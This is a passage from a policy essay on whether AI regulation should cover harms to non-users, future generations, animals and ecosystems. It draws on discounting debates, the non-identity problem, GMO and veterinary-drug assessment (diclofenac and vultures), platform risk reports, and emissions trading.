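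The Court was firmer about harm with many causes. It applied the duty to prevent significant environmental harm to cumulative emissions, to which every state contributes. It rejected some participants' argument that the duty covers only direct damage across a border, which would exclude climate change. A state therefore can't escape the duty on the grounds that other states are adding to the damage too.

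### Stern, Nordhaus and the discount rate

Even people who agree that future harm matters disagree about how much. The best-known dispute followed a 2006 review for the British government in which the economist Nicholas Stern called for early and deep cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist, favoured a slower start. Much of their disagreement came from the discount rate, which economists often set with a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

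r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, and δ is pure time preference, the discount on wellbeing simply because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption is g, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra euro falls as people get richer. Stern used roughly 0.1% for δ, 1 for η and 1.3% for g, which gives a rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus used about 1%, 2 and 2%, which gives 5%. At those rates, €1 billion of damage in 100 years counts as about €250 million today for Stern and €8 million for Nordhaus.

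The CORE Econ textbook chapter *Lenders and borrowers and differences in wealth* describes Stern as counting all generations equally and Nordhaus as taking the current generation's point of view. That is a fair account of δ, but δ explains only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between their discount rates. The rest comes from ηg, the expectation that our descendants will be richer and will benefit less from an extra euro. Someone can hold that view without caring any less about them. The Cato Institute (2025) says both that it is hard to defend steep discounting just because a harm comes later and that it is unclear how much people today should give up for descendants who will probably be much wealthier.

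Nordhaus also argued that the discount rate should match the returns people can earn in the market. If money invested elsewhere earns 5% a year, it could leave future people better off than a project that returns 2%. This is a good argument if somebody invests the money for them. If a farm saves money by emptying an aquifer and its owners spend the savings, people in 2126 will have neither the water nor any money to make up for it.

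Experts disagree less about discount rates than the original dispute suggests. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) compared a survey of philosophers who had published on discounting with an earlier survey of economists. The median discount rate was 2.4% among the philosophers and 2% among the economists. All but one of the philosophers who answered, and 77% of the economists, found a rate of 2% acceptable. But only 11 philosophers gave a rate, and some of the agreement is a coincidence. The philosophers' median for pure time preference was far lower (0.075% against 0.5%), but their median for η was higher, and the two differences roughly cancelled out.

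The formula works best for losses that money can compensate for. If AI speeds up economic growth, financial losses will matter less to our richer descendants, but no amount of money will bring back an extinct fish species. Growth could even make such losses matter more, because nature would become scarcer relative to other goods. Very large damage could also leave future people poorer than we are, and the formula would then give their losses more weight. Stern's *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2* attributes errors in the debate partly to too little attention to how large the damage might be.

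### The non-identity problem

The British philosopher Derek Parfit identified a problem that no discount rate can solve. Suppose farmers in a valley adopt AI irrigation software in 2026 and benefit from it. As a result, people take different jobs, meet different partners and conceive children at different times than they otherwise would have. After several generations, nobody living in the valley would have been born without the software. Then the wells run dry, and life becomes much harder, though still worth living.

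Nobody in the valley can truthfully say that the software made them worse off, because without it they wouldn't exist. If an act is wrong only when it is bad for someone, emptying the aquifer wasn't wrong. Parfit thought that a great fall in the quality of life must count as some reason against such a choice. If he was right, part of this reasoning is mistaken.

The problem applies only to people whose conception depended on the choice. If the wells ran dry in 2060, many of the victims would be people alive now, and they could complain that the choice had made them worse off.

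For more distant harm, philosophers have proposed several replies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the objections to each. David Boonin accepts the conclusion that nobody did wrong, but most people find it very hard to believe. Others drop the idea that a wrong needs a victim and compare how well lives go, whoever lives them. That deals with the valley, but the simplest version, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, ranks a vast population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one that flourishes, a result Parfit called repugnant.

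Some philosophers appeal to rights. A person might have a right to safe water that others could violate without making that person worse off overall. Parfit replied that people who are glad to be alive might waive such a right. Elizabeth Harman argues that causing someone pain or disease harms them even if they would otherwise not have existed. Critics ask which conditions count as harms, and how someone can be harmed if their life is as good as it could possibly have been.

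Another reply treats "the people of the valley in 2126" as a description that different people could fit. If the software is used, the people who fit it will be worse off than those who would have fitted it otherwise. Parfit doubted that this explains what is wrong with the choice, but it matches how laws are written. The Welsh Act protects "future generations", whoever they turn out to be.

Legislators don't have to settle the dispute, since every reply except Boonin's gives some reason to protect the aquifer. But the problem has already caused real claims to fail. Children with serious genetic conditions have sued over medical negligence, but without that negligence their parents would probably have had a different child. Most courts have rejected these "wrongful life" claims, because negligence law requires a claimant whom the negligence made worse off. A duty to assess harm in advance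 requires no such claimant, so it is better suited than lawsuits to harm that might happen in 2126.

### Animals and ecosystems

AI law could protect some animals while considering only people's interests. For example, a river full of trout is valuable to people who fish in it, drink from it or walk beside it. But this protection would be patchy, because people don't always benefit when animals live well. Most people will never see or eat a deep-sea octopus, and a farmer can make money from hens that live badly.

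Many philosophers think animals also matter for their own sake. Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, base this on sentience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and pleasure. One argument they describe starts from humans with severe cognitive impairments, whose interests clearly matter. Some animals have similar mental abilities, so it would be inconsistent to ignore their interests. Coghlan and Parker don't say how much an animal's interests should weigh against a person's. They sort the ways AI can harm animals into five categories:

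| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate, and illegal or widely condemned | Poachers try to hack the tracking data of protected animals |
| Deliberate, but legal or widely accepted | Smart traps recognise feral animals and spray them with poison |
| Unintended and direct | Self-driving software trained in the northern hemisphere misjudges a hopping kangaroo |
| Unintended and indirect | Mining, data centres and electronic waste damage habitats |
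| Foregone benefits | Drug companies neglect AI for veterinary medicine because other work pays better |

Harm that is both legal and deliberate fits poorly into risk tiers. Designers rarely build AI to injure people, so regulators can mostly treat injury as a sign that something went wrong. But a poison trap that kills the right animal every time is working as intended, and it would pass an accuracy test.

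The trap also shows that "nature" covers different interests, which can conflict. Coghlan and Parker count harm to individual animals, not to species, so they consider the poisoned animal harmed even if its death helps an endangered species survive. A conservationist might welcome the same trap. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that moral concern can extend to the flourishing of ecosystems as well as the welfare of animals. Including ecosystems would cover the seabed under the trawler's net, but this is more controversial because a seabed can't feel anything.

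People who care about the same animal can also disagree about what is good for it. If an automated system kept an animal comfortable in a small pen, someone who thinks welfare depends only on pleasure and pain might approve, while someone who thinks animals also need freedom and company would not. The argument from non-human value is therefore most convincing against severe suffering that serves little purpose. It is much less useful when animals' interests conflict with each other or with the health of an ecosystem.

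### The case for keeping AI law about people

The AI Act's preamble calls AI "a human-centric technology" that should increase human wellbeing, and Du Toit criticises the Act as intentionally anthropocentric. There is a good reason for that choice, because legislators wrote much of the Act for problems that automated decisions create, such as software that rejects people who can't find out why. But the water company's trout die the same way whether the pump schedule comes from AI, a spreadsheet or an engineer. A law about rivers could protect them in all three cases, so it would be odd to protect them only from the AI.

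This defence is weaker when AI makes a new kind of harm possible. Navigation apps, for example, can redirect thousands of drivers to the same street within minutes of an accident, which paper maps could not do.

Remote effects can also be very speculative, like the emissions from oil that Microsoft's software might help ExxonMobil produce, and a regulator who counted all of them could exempt almost no system. The precautionary approach in the Rio Declaration only partly answers this objection, because it applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage. Where such threats exist, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. An emptied aquifer could meet that test, but a faint chance that a chatbot's travel tips will lead people to fly more would not.

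Non-users also gain from AI, so rules that delay it can harm them. Well-designed self-driving cars could kill fewer pedestrians and animals, and image recognition can help catch wildlife traffickers. The philosopher Leonie Bossert stressed the possible benefits to animals in a response to Coghlan and Parker. Coghlan and Parker later replied that a framework of harms can still inform some of people's strongest duties to animals.

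The most worrying objection is that counting everyone could weaken protection for identifiable victims. Suppose fraud-detection software saves millions of taxpayers a total of €20 million but wrongly accuses 200 benefit claimants, who lose a total of €10 million. An assessor who added up everyone's gains and losses would approve it. Under a law based on fundamental rights, the taxpayers' savings can't justify treating the 200 unfairly. Legislators could keep that protection by making duties to other non-users an extra requirement, so that many small gains could not outweigh the claimants' rights. They would still have to pay for more inspectors, since an inspector checking a system's effects on a river has less time to check benefits software.

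Even supporters of animal protection don't want to rely on AI law alone. Coghlan and Parker doubt that ethical principles, self-regulation and risk assessment are enough, and they look to animal welfare, traffic and environmental laws as well as AI law. So the British government can coherently hold that sustainability matters a great deal but belongs in another statute. But that position protects the trout only if another statute limits how much water the company may pump in August.

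## What would an assessment of effects on non-users involve, and would it work?

To assess effects on non-users, somebody would have to identify the people, animals and places that an AI system affects besides its users, predict what will happen to them and later check the prediction. EU law already requires something similar for genetically modified organisms and medicines, and a few laws require weaker versions for software. These duties have changed some products, mostly where an outside body could reject a poor assessment.

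### Smuha's three remedies

Someone who loses €0.50 a year to an AI system will probably never notice, let alone sue. Smuha proposes borrowing three mechanisms from environmental law, which has long dealt with losses like this. All three let the public act without waiting for an injured person to go to court.

One option is a public assessment before a system goes into use. Smuha gives the example of a public administration that wants to use AI to help it make decisions. Before designing or buying the system, the administration would assess the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, publish the result on its website and invite comments from anyone interested. If it went ahead, it would have to evaluate the system regularly and open it to independent auditors.

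Smuha also wants independent monitoring like that of the European Environment Agency, which gathers information on the state of the environment for officials and the public. A new or existing agency would track AI systems' short- and long-term effects on society. Of the three remedies, only this one could add up the harm from fifty systems that each cost a bystander €0.50, because each provider knows only about its own system.

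The remaining proposal is to give people rights to obtain information, comment on decisions and challenge them in court without having to prove personal harm. These rights follow the Aarhus Convention. Information has to come first, because people can't contest an assessment they don't know about. In Catalonia, the prison authorities have used an algorithm called RisCanvi since 2009 to help predict which prisoners will reoffend. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, report that prisoners received no information about the assessment or its consequences, and that journalists had to uncover the details.

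Smuha would start with public bodies but thinks the same rights could extend to private systems that have become part of public life, such as social media. A navigation app that redirects traffic on public streets seems to merit the same treatment, although Smuha doesn't discuss one.

The final AI Act goes further than the 2021 draft that Smuha criticised. Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may now complain to a national authority without showing that they were harmed. But the complaint must allege a breach, and the Act places almost no duties on a navigation app in the minimal-risk tier. The Act also doesn't set up an equivalent of the European Environment Agency.

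### From environmental statements to algorithmic ones

American lawyers suggested copying environmental assessment some years earlier. In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), the law professor Andrew Selbst proposed that police forces publish "algorithmic impact statements" before adopting software that predicts crime. He modelled these on environmental impact statements, so the police would have to compare alternatives and respond to public comments.

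The AI Now Institute, a research group, proposed extending this to all public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker, 2018). Each agency would publish a list of its automated systems. Before buying a system, it would assess the effects on the communities concerned and take comments. People could challenge an inadequate assessment. The institute also wanted outside researchers to have continuing access to measure effects over time, a kind of follow-up that environmental assessments seldom get. But the proposal covered only government systems and focused mostly on unfairness to people.

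Selbst had become less optimistic by 2021. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* distinguishes two possible aims of an assessment, which are to make developers think about harm early enough to prevent it and to create a record that lawmakers can learn from. Selbst expects companies to undermine the first aim, because they want to avoid liability and protect profits, and will tend to turn an open-ended inquiry into a compliance exercise. The record could still be useful to lawmakers even if that happens.

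Nobody knows how much traffic navigation apps send down residential streets, and the companies that could find out have no duty to. An assessment that didn't change an app could still help non-users by giving a council the figures it needs to close a street, or by giving legislators a reason to act, but only if the company had to publish the figures or hand them to a regulator.

### Genetically modified organisms

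The EU rules on genetically modified organisms are probably the closest existing model for assessing a product's effects on non-users. Directive 2001/18/EC requires a company that wants to sell a modified crop to assess its effects on human health and the environment in general, not just on the users, the farmers who sow it. The assessment must cover direct and indirect effects, both immediate and delayed. Indirect effects occur through a chain of events, which can include changes in how people use or manage something. Delayed effects may appear only later, perhaps after the crop has gone.

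| | Immediate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A crop that makes its own insecticide kills a harmless caterpillar that eats it | The insecticide builds up in the soil and harms worms some years later |
| Indirect | Farmers switch to a stronger weedkiller because the crop can survive it, and wild flowers disappear that summer | Birds that ate the weed seeds become rarer over the next decade |

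For each possible effect, the company assesses how severe and how likely it would be, then proposes ways to manage the risk. It must also analyse the long-term effects that build up as authorities approve more such crops. After approval, it must check whether the harms it predicted are occurring and keep a general watch for harms it did not foresee. It must apply to renew the approval at least every ten years.

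The most obvious gap in AI rules is that they don't require providers to cover the indirect effects that arise when a product changes what people do. The provider of a navigation app doesn't have to describe how the resulting traffic affects a street, whereas a seed company must include the effects on a field when farmers spray it in the ways the seed makes possible.

Such effects can also be measured. Between 2000 and 2002, British researchers tested several crops, each in about 60 or more fields. They sowed half of every field with a variety genetically modified to survive a weedkiller and the other half with a conventional variety. The results of these Farm Scale Evaluations, published from 2003, showed fewer weeds, bees and butterflies in the modified beet and spring oilseed rape than in the conventional crops. Modified maize was better for wildlife than conventional maize. The differences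 came from the weedkillers, not the plants' genes. In 2004 the British government opposed growing the modified beet and rape if they were managed as they had been in the trials.

There are two reasons to be cautious about copying this system. First, only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, has been grown commercially in the EU in recent years. Much of the reason is political. Governments have often voted against crops that the EU's own scientists considered safe, and a software company could reasonably fear the same treatment. Second, the rules depend on how a plant was made. A weedkiller-resistant crop bred by conventional methods can have the same effect on wild flowers as a modified one, but it needs no assessment under the directive. A law that required an assessment of a pump schedule produced by AI, but not of an identical one produced with a spreadsheet, would have the same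 flaw.

### Diclofenac and the vultures

The EU also looks past the user when it reviews medicines, and one medicine shows how far a harm can travel.

Diclofenac is a painkiller that people have taken since the 1970s. Indian farmers began giving it to cattle on a large scale in about 1994, after generic versions made it cheap. The drug worked well, but farmers commonly left dead cattle in the open for vultures, and an animal that died soon after treatment carried enough diclofenac to destroy a vulture's kidneys. The white-rumped vulture, once among the world's most common large birds of prey, declined by more than 99% in India in about fifteen years. Green and colleagues calculated in 2004 that the drug could explain the collapse even if fewer than one carcass in a hundred held a lethal dose.

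*Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan* (2004) traced the decline to a drug given to livestock. The cause had been unknown for years, and researchers had suspected a virus. Oaks and colleagues found diclofenac in vultures that had died of kidney failure, and produced the same disease by feeding vultures meat from treated livestock. India, Pakistan and Nepal moved to ban veterinary diclofenac in 2006.

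By then people were dying too. Without vultures, carcasses rotted in fields and near water, and feral dogs, which can carry rabies, had more to eat. In *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (2024), the economists Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan compared Indian districts that had been good vulture habitat with other districts, before and after the drug became cheap. Death rates in the former vulture districts rose by more than 4% relative to the others. That implies roughly 100,000 extra deaths a year between 2000 and 2005, or about half a million in all.

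The exact figure depends on assuming that the two sets of districts would otherwise have changed in the same way, and India was changing quickly in those years. But the comparison is reasonable, and each step in the chain of causes is plausible. The harm was also diffuse, delayed and borne by non-users, so no doctor treating a rabies patient would have thought to report the case as a reaction to a cattle painkiller.

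### What a review would have caught

A standard environmental review would probably have missed this. EU reviews of veterinary medicines begin by estimating how much of the drug will reach the environment. Most stop there if the expected concentration in soil is below 100 micrograms per kilogram, or if farmers will treat individual animals. Diclofenac, which farmers injected into lame or sick cattle, could well have passed at that stage.

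Going on to the later stage might not have helped, because the usual tests there use organisms from soil, water and dung, not birds that eat carcasses. Even a test on a scavenging bird could have misled the assessors if they had chosen the wrong species. Rattner and colleagues reported in 2008 that American turkey vultures showed no sign of poisoning at more than 100 times the dose that kills Asian vultures.

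EU assessors have also generally assumed that a new generic version of a veterinary drug does not add to pollution, because a field holds the same number of treated animals whichever brand the farmer buys. In India, however, one such drug spread because cheap generics became available. An assessor of AI could make the same mistake by assuming that people would use an expensive service just as much if it were free.

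The EU guidelines do let assessors continue past the first stage when they have a specific reason for concern. An assessor who had considered which animals eat dead cattle might have found such a reason. But monitoring offered a better chance of detecting the harm than prediction did. Ornithologists had documented the vultures' decline by the late 1990s, several years before anyone linked it to the drug. An agency with both bird counts and drug sales data might have made the connection sooner, if its staff had thought to look for one.

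The ban itself needed monitoring because, after 2006, some Indian farmers treated cattle with diclofenac sold for human use, which came in large vials. They did this until the government limited vials of the human drug to 3 millilitres in 2015.

### Can an environmental finding block a medicine?

In the EU, risks to the environment can lead authorities to refuse a veterinary medicine. The EU's veterinary regulation includes "any risk of undesirable effects on the environment" in the balance of benefits and risks, according to guidance from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and the authority refuses the medicine if the risks outweigh the benefits. A stricter rule applies to medicines for food-producing animals. If a medicine contains a substance that persists in the environment, builds up in living things and is toxic, authorities must refuse it unless the substance is essential to prevent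 or control a serious risk to animal health, EMA explains.

Authorities have rarely used the power. By October 2019 the EU had centrally authorised 108 veterinary pharmaceuticals, not counting vaccines and similar products, and about 95% had needed only the first stage of review. In 2018 EMA's veterinary committee recommended refusing a new product on environmental grounds for the first time, because the product, a treatment for parasites in cattle, threatened insects that live in dung. The EU also withdrew medicines containing zinc oxide, which farmers fed to piglets to prevent diarrhoea and which builds up in soil where farmers spread the piglets' manure. The review system did deal with this slow, cumulative harm, but only after the medicines had been in use for years.

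The case of diclofenac shows that having the power to prevent harm to non-users does not ensure that regulators will prevent it. Spain authorised a version for livestock in 2013, nine years after Oaks and colleagues published their findings, although Spain has most of Europe's vultures. The authorities relied on prescriptions and carcass disposal rules to protect the birds. In 2014 EMA concluded that vultures could be at risk, but the EU left the decision to member states. In 2021 researchers reported that the drug had poisoned a cinereous vulture found dead in Spain.

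For human medicines, by contrast, *Directive 2004/27/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) specifies that environmental effects "should not constitute a criterion for refusal", although companies have long had to assess them. The directive includes environmental harm in its definition of a medicine's risks but leaves it out of the balance between risk and benefit. The reason is that few people would withhold a cancer drug from a patient to protect fish downstream.

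That rule is about to change. The EU published a new directive and regulation on medicines on 3 December 2026. They enter into force on 23 December, and most provisions apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Getting ready for the EU Pharma Package Part 2*, a law firm's guide to the text that negotiators had agreed, describes the new powers:

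- An authority can refuse a medicine if the environmental assessment is incomplete or poorly supported, or if the company has not done enough to reduce the risks it found.
- It can still approve the medicine, on condition that the company does more studies or reduces the risk, if the company had good reasons for the gaps.
- It can suspend or revoke an existing approval if the company fails to deal with a serious environmental risk.

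Several other features would be useful for AI. Companies must update the assessment when new information could change its conclusions, whereas the old assessment, according to the guide, was done once with no follow-up. EMA will keep a public register of environmental studies and review them by active substance, so that makers of different drugs with the same ingredient can use the same evidence. Where several products raise the same concern, authorities will encourage a joint study.

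An AI regulator could take the same approach to fifty route planners or fifty rent-setting tools. It could commission one study of all of them together, with each provider supplying its own share of the data. This would cost less than fifty separate reports and would show the tools' total effect.

### How similar duties for software have performed

Canada has required federal departments to assess automated decision systems since 2019. Its questionnaire gives ecosystems very little weight in the score, but a published assessment can still be informative. Few were published in the early years. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, counted five and reported that Treasury Board staff had taken no disciplinary action under the rules. They attributed the low number partly to the pandemic and to the rules' exclusion of systems older than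 April 2020, but also thought that many institutions might not have known about the requirement.

Departments have published more assessments since. The same review found that outside experts' reports on the systems could stay secret and that the deadline for publishing an assessment was unclear. The government tightened both requirements in 2023. Bitar and colleagues were civil servants reviewing their own employer's policy, which makes their criticism more credible, but neither they nor anyone else has shown how often an assessment changed a system.

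A New York City law shows that compliance is hard to check when companies decide for themselves whether a duty applies. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does, so an outsider can't tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law.

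### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires an impact assessment from some deployers, but not from providers. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must complete one before using most Annex III systems. So must any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants does not have to, even though its system is high-risk.

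The assessment must identify the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect in the setting where the deployer will use it. That wording can cover some bystanders, such as claimants' children when a council uses AI to assess benefit claims. It does not cover fish, however, and the article exempts all systems in the critical infrastructure area. The water company would therefore not have to do this assessment even if its pump scheduler were high-risk.

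Nobody yet knows how well it will work, because the duty doesn't begin until December 2027, along with the other duties for Annex III systems. Russo Botero and Scott expect trouble because the deployer assesses itself by filling in a template and sending it to a national authority. They worry about a "tick box culture", and want affected groups to take part in an assessment that could lead the deployer to abandon the system. Their concerns are predictions, and come from a report for a Spanish consumer federation that campaigns on the issue, but New York's experience makes them easy to believe.

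### Risk reports from large platforms

The best evidence comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. Every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks they pose to society, the largest online platforms and search engines must assess those risks. They must consider illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public security, public health, the protection of children and people's wellbeing. The duty covers harm from how people use the service as well as from its design. It also covers harm to non-users, since a manipulated election affects citizens who don't use the platform.

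Each platform must reduce the risks it finds and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The first assessments were due in 2023, but the public saw them only in late 2024, after the first audits.

The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition that follows the Act, reviewed the reports in 2025. It found too little data to check the platforms' conclusions and little sign that platforms had consulted the people at risk. It also found that the reports paid too much attention to what users post compared with how the platforms' design spreads it. The auditors did report breaches, so they were not simply approving whatever their clients had done. But a platform chooses its own auditor, and auditors have no agreed standard for deciding whether an assessment of harm to public debate is good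 enough.

The Commission's interventions are more encouraging. In April 2024 it opened a case against TikTok, which had launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok had not assessed the risks first, and the Commission was concerned about addiction, especially among children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. In July 2025 the Commission provisionally found that the shopping platform Temu had underestimated the risk of illegal products. Temu's assessment relied on general industry information, whereas the Commission's test shoppers found unsafe toys and electronics on the site.

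In both cases an outside body could compare what the company had written with what the product did, and impose a penalty. It is much harder to attribute any effect to the reports that nobody tested in this way. The TikTok case concerned users, and there is no comparable success yet for bystanders or ecosystems. The Act's list of risks does not include the environment.

Google Maps has been on the Digital Services Act's list of very large platforms since 2023, so Google already has to assess its risks every year. Traffic on side streets fits the Act's risk categories poorly. Google could treat the resulting noise and injuries as a public health risk, but the Act doesn't specifically require it to count cars.

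### An assessment for a navigation app

A useful assessment of a navigation app could be quite short. The main task is to measure what the apps do and act when the effect is large. The apps would not need approval in advance, since they are already in use and the damage to a street is reversible.

| Part | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Parties | Residents of side streets and main roads, pedestrians, cyclists, bus passengers, ambulance crews, drivers without the app |
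| Baseline | Traffic on each street when the app does not send through traffic along it |
| Indicators | Through vehicles per hour, speed, noise, injuries, total travel time, carbon dioxide |
| Trigger | A set number of extra vehicles a day from all apps combined |
| Response | A review by the council and the providers, with a deadline |

The hardest part is estimating what traffic would be without the app. Old traffic counts are a poor guide, as Britain's revised figures showed, and traffic changes for many reasons besides apps. But a provider could run an experiment that nobody else can. Each week, it could randomly choose half of a city's neighbourhoods and set its software to send fewer drivers down residential short cuts there. The difference in traffic between the two halves would be a good estimate of the app's effect. This is the same idea as sowing half a field with each kind of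 beet. Whole neighbourhoods would work better than single streets, because drivers kept off one street tend to use the next one. Some drivers would remember the short cut and use it anyway, so the estimate would be somewhat too low.

Noise shows why the indicators have to take account of where the cars go. If speeds and types of vehicle stay the same, the change in average noise in decibels is:

10 × log₁₀(new traffic ÷ old traffic)

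Suppose an app sends an extra 1,500 cars a day down a street. On a quiet street that normally carries 500 cars a day, traffic quadruples and noise rises by 6 decibels, which residents will certainly notice. On a main road that carries 8,000, noise rises by about 0.7 decibels, which they probably won't notice. This is a reason to keep through traffic on main roads, but people who live there already put up with more noise and dirtier air, and there may be many more of them. An assessment based only on side-street residents would miss them, even though the simulation by Cornacchia and colleagues suggests they may get most of the extra traffic.

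The trigger should apply to all the apps together. Suppose the limit is 500 extra vehicles a day, and three apps send 300, 250 and 200 down the same street. The street gets 750 extra vehicles, even though each provider is below the limit. Each provider would therefore report its totals for every street and hour to a public body, which would add them up. The body would not need to know who made the trips.

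Once traffic passed the limit, the council and the providers might have 60 days to agree on a remedy. For example, the apps could stop routing drivers down the street at school times, or the council could put up a one-way sign, which would sometimes be cheaper. In either case, the review would have to check where the cars went next.

This would be harder for most of the other systems in this area. Rent-setting software also produces numerical records, and an agency could compare rents in similar buildings with and without it. But for tools that find oil, the company would have to estimate how much it would have found without them, and it could not check the estimate with a randomised trial. Farm monitoring is somewhere in between, because a trial could compare welfare in barns with and without cameras but could not easily show whether cameras lead the industry to keep more animals.

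### Which objections have evidence behind them

Cost is a weaker objection for large providers than for small ones. If the navigation assessment cost €500,000 a year, a company with 20 million users would pay 2.5 cents per user. A start-up with 20,000 users would pay €25 per user, which could put it out of business. These figures are invented, and reliable ones for software don't seem to exist. It would be sensible to require the full assessment only from providers whose systems affect very many people, as the Digital Services Act does with its user threshold, and to ask small providers only for their traffic totals. The worst costs of environmental assessment come from delay and lawsuits, and an assessment that did not hold up a launch would avoid most of those.

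The lack of metrics is a serious problem for only some harms. Cars, rents and vultures can all be counted. Smuha concedes that damage to something like the rule of law is much harder to measure than an oil spill, and suggests breaking such interests into parts, as existing rule-of-law indexes do. Assessors may still study only the harms that are easy to measure. In *Artificial intelligence, the earth system, and the law*, du Toit (2025) considers EU and British rules on AI too human-centred, but still concentrates on energy, carbon and water because data on them are the easiest to get. An assessment confined to those three would not cover the trawler's effect on fish.

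The objection to self-assessment has the most evidence behind it. Employers in New York could decide that the law didn't apply to them, and Temu's own assessment missed products that test shoppers found. But medicine companies also carry out their own environmental studies, and that system works tolerably well because a regulator checks the studies and can refuse the product. The weakness of self-assessment is therefore that often nobody with independent data and the power to refuse checks the company's work.

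Critics also expect assessments to become paperwork, and the evidence for that is mixed. Environmental assessments change projects' designs more often than they stop projects. The platforms' first reports were thin, but the requirement to produce one was the basis for the Commission's case against TikTok. Assessments are most likely to become paperwork when their results have no consequences, as when a deployer files a template that nobody reads. The numerical trigger in the navigation example is meant to prevent that, since a street with 750 extra cars would get a review whatever the provider had written about it. Companies would then have a reason to dispute how the cars are counted, and the public body would need enough staff and expertise to answer them.

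## Could environmental, liability and competition law handle these harms instead?

The best reason to leave the risk tiers unchanged is that these harms are usually just as bad when AI isn't involved. Carbon dioxide from burning oil warms the climate equally whether a machine or a geologist found the oil. Tenants who overpay by $70 a month lose the same amount whether their landlords coordinate through software or in person. A law aimed at the harm covers every cause of it. An AI law would miss landlords who coordinate in person, and it might push companies back towards older methods that do just as much damage.

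Separate rules also tend to overlap. A water authority already knows how much water its river can spare in August, while an AI regulator would have to find out. If both imposed conditions, the water company would have twice the paperwork, with little extra protection for the river's fish. Courts may not need to wait for legislators, as the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue in the Technology Policy Institute's *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*.

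How far this argument holds depends on the type of law. Laws that set an overall limit work well for harm spread over millions of people, but laws that compensate victims work poorly. Most compensation laws also set deadlines for claims.

### Capping the total

The EU's emissions trading system covers power stations, heavy industry, flights within Europe and large ships, which together produce about 40% of the EU's greenhouse gases. Legislators cap the total emissions from these sources and lower the cap every year. The authorities auction allowances or give them away, and each allowance permits one tonne of carbon dioxide. Every operator measures its emissions for the year and hands back one allowance for each tonne. An operator that falls short pays a fine of more than €100 for each tonne not covered and still has to buy the missing allowances.

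Companies can trade the allowances. Suppose avoiding a tonne of emissions costs one factory €40 and another €100, and an allowance costs €70, roughly the price in recent years. The first factory cuts its emissions and sells its spare allowance, gaining €30, while the second buys the allowance and saves €30. Total emissions stay under the cap, and no official has to decide which factory should make the cut.

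Nobody has to trace the harm to a particular system either. Suppose a hiring tool's servers use 10 megawatt-hours of gas-fired electricity a year. Generating it releases about four tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the power station needs €280 worth of allowances and passes the cost on in its prices. If 10,000 companies run such tools, the power stations report all 40,000 tonnes without knowing what the electricity was for. An AI regulator who assessed the tools one at a time would probably have ignored them all, because each accounts for so little.

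An extra AI rule might not reduce emissions at all. If the EU forced data centres to use less electricity, power stations would need fewer emission allowances, and other companies could buy the spare ones and emit more. A reserve that cancels some surplus allowances weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, estimated that the system avoided more than a billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or about 3.8% of emissions, which is a useful but modest reduction. A cap protects people only if legislators set it low enough. In this case, a recession left companies with far more allowances than they needed, and in 2013 the price fell below €5.

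Caps also suit delayed harm, because a carbon market can run without a discount rate or proof of what a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2026 will do a century later. Legislators still have to estimate that harm and decide how much to discount it when they choose the cap, but they do this once rather than for every product.

The main weakness of carbon pricing is its coverage. The EU will not extend it to fuel for cars and home heating until 2028. Worldwide, carbon prices applied to about 28% of emissions in 2025, by the World Bank's count. The United States has no national carbon price. If software helps ExxonMobil pump more oil in Texas and someone burns it there, the company and its customers pay nothing for the damage to the climate, so an AI law that counted those emissions would not duplicate an existing charge.

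Fishing quotas work in a similar way. EU ministers set a total allowable catch for most commercial fish stocks each year, so a trawler with AI-assisted sonar should fill its share sooner without catching more. Ministers have often set quotas above the scientific advice, and a quota doesn't protect the seabed, though the EU has banned bottom trawling below 800 metres. These problems are reasons to fix fisheries law. Classing the sonar as high-risk would do little to protect fish stocks if the quota is too high.

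Traffic is a more mixed case. EU air-quality law limits pollution regardless of why the cars are there. Its 2024 revision, which member states must write into national law by 11 December 2026, lets people claim compensation when an authority's deliberate or negligent breach of the limits damages their health. They wouldn't need to prove that a navigation app was to blame. But EU law sets no equivalent limit for traffic noise, and traffic can make a street unpleasant and dangerous to cross long before pollution exceeds the legal limits.

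### Competition law and rents

EU competition law bans companies from making agreements or coordinating in ways that restrict competition. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without calculating what any one customer lost. People who overpaid can also claim damages. They have at least five years to sue, and that period can't start until the infringement has ended and they know about it or should have known.

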